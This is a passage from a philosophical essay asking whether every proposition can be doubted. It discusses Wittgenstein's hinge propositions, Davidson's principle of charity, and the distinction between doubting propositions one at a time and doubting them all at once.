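It is hardest to tell whether a believer still grasps a proposition when doubt about it affects every use of some word, as it did with "not" for the arbiter who couldn't fault Curry's argument. A defender of indubitability should look for a candidate among such propositions.

We can also easily describe a person who couldn't exist. One example is a barber who is a man of the village and shaves all the village men who don't shave themselves, and nobody else. He sounds ordinary, but if he shaves himself, then he doesn't, and if he doesn't, then he does. If the strict inferentialists are right about meaning, Peter is impossible too, though less obviously.

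Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, complain that many philosophers treat whatever they can imagine as possible, such as a brain in a vat that gets all its experiences from a computer. They quote Angélique Thébert, who argues that we understand the sceptic in such stories only as a fictional character, cut off from the shared practices that give words their meaning. This worry is reasonable for a brain in a vat but much weaker for Peter, who takes part in shared practices by working with colleagues and publishing articles.

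McGee, the illusionists and the eliminativists are real doubters, which is the best evidence that such doubters are possible. Peter combines opinions that real people have held separately, since followers of Aristotle shared his view of "every" and plenty of people believe conspiracy theories. It's hard to see what would stop one person from holding both. We have little evidence that the arbiter is possible beyond the description itself.

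### From a few successes to every proposition

Even if all these examples work, they cover perhaps a dozen propositions out of infinitely many, and a pattern that holds in many cases can fail in the next. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Similarly, the next proposition someone tries to doubt could be indubitable.

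Philosophers chose these dozen claims because they could think of none harder to doubt. If somebody can doubt that every vixen is a vixen, nobody will expect "Paris is in France" to be beyond doubt. But this reasoning works only if we know which claims are hardest to doubt, and Putnam found a harder one than Aristotle's just by weakening the law of non-contradiction.

A defender can also make propositions that are harder to doubt by joining candidates with "or", as in "Every vixen is a vixen, or I exist, or there is some experience." Anyone who accepts one part will normally infer the whole, so a doubter would have to doubt all three parts at once. Stephen could do that if he also agreed with Lichtenberg about the self and Frankish about experience. But the defender can keep adding parts, and there may be a limit to how much one thinker can doubt at once.

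Someone with an unusual theory of "or" could still doubt the long sentence without doubting much else. Suppose a thinker applies to "or" the weak tables that Simon applied to "and" but, unlike Simon, accepts only what is true. She gives "Every vixen is a vixen" the value 1/2 because of the borderline ancestors. One indefinite part is enough to give the long sentence the value 1/2, so she withholds assent from it, although she is quite sure that she exists and is having experiences. An inferentialist will object that going from "A" to "A or B" is part of what "or" means, but this is the same objection as the one to Peter, and it is no stronger here.

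### One at a time and all at once

"Everything can be doubted" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Let D(*x*, *p*) mean that *x* doubts *p*, and let ◇ mean "possibly", ∀ "for every" and ∃ "there is at least one".

- **One at a time:** ∀*p* ◇∃*x* D(*x*, *p*). For every proposition, there could be somebody who doubts it.
- **All at once:** ◇∃*x* ∀*p* D(*x*, *p*). There could be somebody who doubts every proposition.

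If one person could doubt every proposition at once, then each proposition is one that somebody could doubt. The reverse doesn't follow. Suppose there were only two propositions, *p* and *q*, and only two possible situations. In one, Ann doubts *p* and believes *q*, and in the other she doubts *q* and believes *p*. Each proposition is then open to doubt, but nobody could doubt both. The recipe for doubters supports only the claim that each proposition is one that somebody could doubt, which could be true even if universal doubt is impossible.

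There is a quick argument that universal doubt is impossible. By the test that Peter passed, a person who doubts a proposition thinks that it might well be false. So she accepts that it might well be false, but if she doubted everything, she would have to withhold assent from that too. A more modest doubter could instead refrain from believing anything, as Freitag and Zinke think Descartes' method requires. Whether she could doubt everything in this way depends on whether a person with no beliefs could consider a proposition at all. Wittgenstein and Davidson both give reasons to think that she couldn't.

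### Wittgenstein's hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* (1969) collects notes from the last year and a half of his life. In them he responds to G. E. Moore, who had listed things he knew for certain, such as that he had two hands. In section 115, Wittgenstein writes that a person who tried to doubt everything wouldn't get as far as doubting anything, because "the game of doubting itself presupposes certainty". In section 341, he adds that our questions and doubts depend on some propositions being exempt from doubt, like the hinges on which a door turns.

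One of Wittgenstein's reasons is that someone who wants to doubt whether this is his hand has to use the word "hand". If he doubts everything, he must also doubt whether that word means anything, and if he has the same doubt about all his words, he hasn't managed to express a doubt. He might reply that he can use a word without believing anything about it. But for Wittgenstein, using words without questioning them is already a kind of certainty.

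Another reason is that doubting requires some settled beliefs, because a person who can doubt knows what would count as a reason for the doubt and what would settle it. Fogelman (2022), in *Beyond Doubt, Beyond Justification*, discusses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who keeps interrupting his teacher with doubts about whether things exist and what words mean. Wittgenstein says the pupil hasn't learned how to ask questions, just as a man hasn't learned how to look for things if he keeps reopening the same drawer to see whether the missing object is there now.

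The ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics, who tried to live without holding opinions, may have come closest to universal doubt. R. J. Hankinson has defended the idea that they could live by reacting to how things appeared. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard reply that someone who says only that it *seems* to be raining, and then takes an umbrella, hasn't suspended judgement. They add that the Pyrrhonists exempted many propositions from doubt, which made their way of life possible.

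Wittgenstein gives good reasons for rejecting universal doubt, but they don't show that any particular proposition is indubitable. Fogelman points out that being *exempt* from doubt is different from being *beyond* doubt. A student writing an essay on Wittgenstein assumes that the English translations are reliable, because otherwise the essay would never get written. The student could check the translations afterwards, but would then have to rely on dictionaries, which also contain mistakes. Each enquiry has to take something for granted, but it can be something different each time. This is compatible with Quine's view that no statement is immune to revision, and with Wilfrid Sellars's remark that science "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once".

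Wittgenstein went further and held that some propositions are beyond doubt. On Fogelman's reading, a proposition is beyond doubt for a person if, given everything else she knows, it is inconceivable that she is mistaken about it. Indubitability is therefore relative to a person. I can't doubt that I have two hands, but a blind man talking to me can. One of Wittgenstein's examples was that nobody had ever been to the moon, which became false the year his editors published *On Certainty*. Fogelman partly defends him, since it is still beyond doubt that nobody got there without advanced technology.

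Perhaps a few propositions, such as that the earth has existed for many years, are beyond doubt for everybody in this sense. Wittgenstein says he would take a man who doubted whether he had a body to be a half-wit, and wouldn't know how to convince him. But he allows that a doubt can have causes instead of reasons. One of Cotard's patients might doubt that he has a body because he is ill. His doubt would still refute the claim that no possible thinker doubts that he has a body. Wittgenstein might refuse to call this doubting, because the man's behaviour isn't part of our practice of asking and answering questions. That seems too narrow a use of "doubt", since the man sincerely withholds assent and acts accordingly.

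### Whether hinges are propositions

It is disputed whether Wittgenstein's hinges are propositions at all, so they may not give a defender of indubitability what he wants. Moyal-Sharrock, in *Restoring certainty*, argues that hinges aren't propositions, because propositions are true or false and hinges are neither. She compares hinges to rules. People have to treat a rod as the kind of thing that has a length before anyone can say that this rod is three feet long. In her view, these basic certainties are ways of acting. We get up from a chair without first checking that we have two feet, and we put the certainty into words only when we teach or do philosophy. She thinks that if hinges were propositions, each would need support from another and the regress would never end.

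Annalisa Coliva holds that hinges are both judgements and rules. Moyal-Sharrock answers that the same words can do either job, but not both at once for the same person. If someone in the next room asks her to keep still while he switches on an alarm, and she shouts "I am not moving", her words inform him but, for her, only express a certainty she already has. *Which Hinge Epistemology between Animal, Biscopic, and Constitutivist?* defends Coliva's view against both Moyal-Sharrock and Duncan Pritchard. Fogelman doubts that hinges are rules at all, because "I have two hands" doesn't lay down what counts as evidence for anything and is more like a move in a game than one of its rules.

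Pritchard thinks that hinges are propositions, but that our certainty about them is visceral, doesn't rest on reasons, and survives even when we realise that we have no grounds for it. He uses section 613 of *On Certainty* to distinguish hinges from things we merely know very well. If water froze over a gas flame, Wittgenstein would be astonished but would leave the matter to physicists, but doubting that the man in front of him was the friend he had known for years would "drag everything with it and plunge it into chaos".

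Each of these views leaves the defender without an indubitable proposition. If Moyal-Sharrock is right, nobody can doubt a hinge, but only because a hinge, like a handshake, is not a proposition. When the same words do express a proposition, as they did for the man with the alarm, somebody can doubt it. If Coliva or Pritchard is right, hinges are propositions, but they are exempt from doubt because of the part they play in our thinking or the grip they have on us. Neither reason would stop a thinker with a different outlook from doubting them. Some people even doubt the identity of an old friend. Patients with the Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, while many of their other beliefs stay in place.

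### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson's argument starts from the problem of understanding a man whose language nobody has ever translated. You can't tell what his words mean without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what his words mean. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which is to assume that most of the man's beliefs are true, as far as you can judge. If he makes the same noise whenever a rabbit runs past, you suppose that the noise is about rabbits. If you supposed instead that he was usually wrong about what was in front of him, you could never work out what he was wrong about.

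Davidson thought anything meaningful must be open to interpretation of this kind. It follows that nobody can be mostly mistaken, because someone whom no interpreter could credit with mostly true beliefs would have no beliefs at all. The argument is about false beliefs, but it seems to extend to universal doubt. Someone who assented to nothing would give an interpreter no evidence of what he meant. If he said "no" only when there was a rabbit, an interpreter would take his "no" to mean "yes".

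One objection is that the interpreter could be wrong too. Pritchard (2013), in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism*, explains that Davidson at first answered it by imagining an omniscient interpreter, who would also have to find most of our beliefs true. Kirk Ludwig objected that we could just as well imagine an "omnignorant" interpreter, who is mostly wrong about the world and would have to find us mostly wrong as well. Davidson later said he regretted the example. His better answer was that, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. If rabbits regularly cause the man's belief, it is a belief about rabbits, so he can't be regularly wrong in thinking that a rabbit is there.

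Barry Stroud and A. C. Genova thought that an argument of this kind shows only that we must *regard* most beliefs as true. That may be enough here, since we are asking what a thinker could doubt. The claim that every thought must be interpretable is more questionable, because it isn't obvious that a solitary thinker whom nobody could understand is impossible.

Even if Davidson is right, he hasn't identified a proposition that nobody can doubt. A believer may need mostly true beliefs without needing any particular one, just as a committee may need six of its ten members present to hold a meeting without needing any particular member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an interpreter may have to take back any particular attribution of belief, even though the principle of charity stays in force. Davidson claimed only a "legitimate presumption" of truth for each belief that fits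 with most of the others, in a passage that *Davidson and coherence* (2012) quotes.

A defender could propose "Most of my beliefs are true" instead, but this can be doubted too, even if Davidson is right that it is true of everyone who thinks it. As with the self-verifying thoughts, people can doubt a thought that must be true whenever they think it, and sceptics have doubted this one for centuries.

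### Propositions nobody can grasp

If the universe contains infinitely many stars, some proposition gives the exact mass of every one of them. No human could grasp that proposition, and perhaps no possible thinker could. If none could, then none could doubt it either, so it would be indubitable by the definition of metaphysical indubitability.

This result is trivial. Anyone who could grasp the proposition's negation could grasp the proposition, so nobody can grasp the negation either. The negation therefore also counts as indubitable, although one of the two is false. Nobody can believe either, so neither can serve as a foundation for knowledge. The sensible remedy is to restrict both the definition of "indubitable" and the one-at-a-time claim to propositions that some possible thinker can grasp.

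There might still be propositions that only an unlimited mind could grasp. If such a mind had to be omniscient, it would have no doubts, and those propositions would be indubitable in a less trivial way. But a mind could grasp a proposition without knowing whether it is true. For example, a mind large enough to hold a claim about the mass of every star might never have observed any of them, and it could reasonably doubt the claim.

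### The claim applied to itself

If every proposition can be doubted, then so can the proposition that every proposition can be doubted. This doesn't refute it, because a true proposition can be doubted. Anyone who thinks Descartes found an indubitable truth already doubts that each proposition, taken one at a time, can be doubted, but that claim could still be true. "Every statement is false" does refute itself, because if it were true it would be false.

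"I doubt everything" is harder to defend than "every proposition can be doubted." Someone who doubts everything also doubts that she doubts everything, so she can't sincerely say that she does. If she asserts only that every proposition can be doubted, she has to admit that somebody could doubt that claim too, but she needn't doubt it herself.
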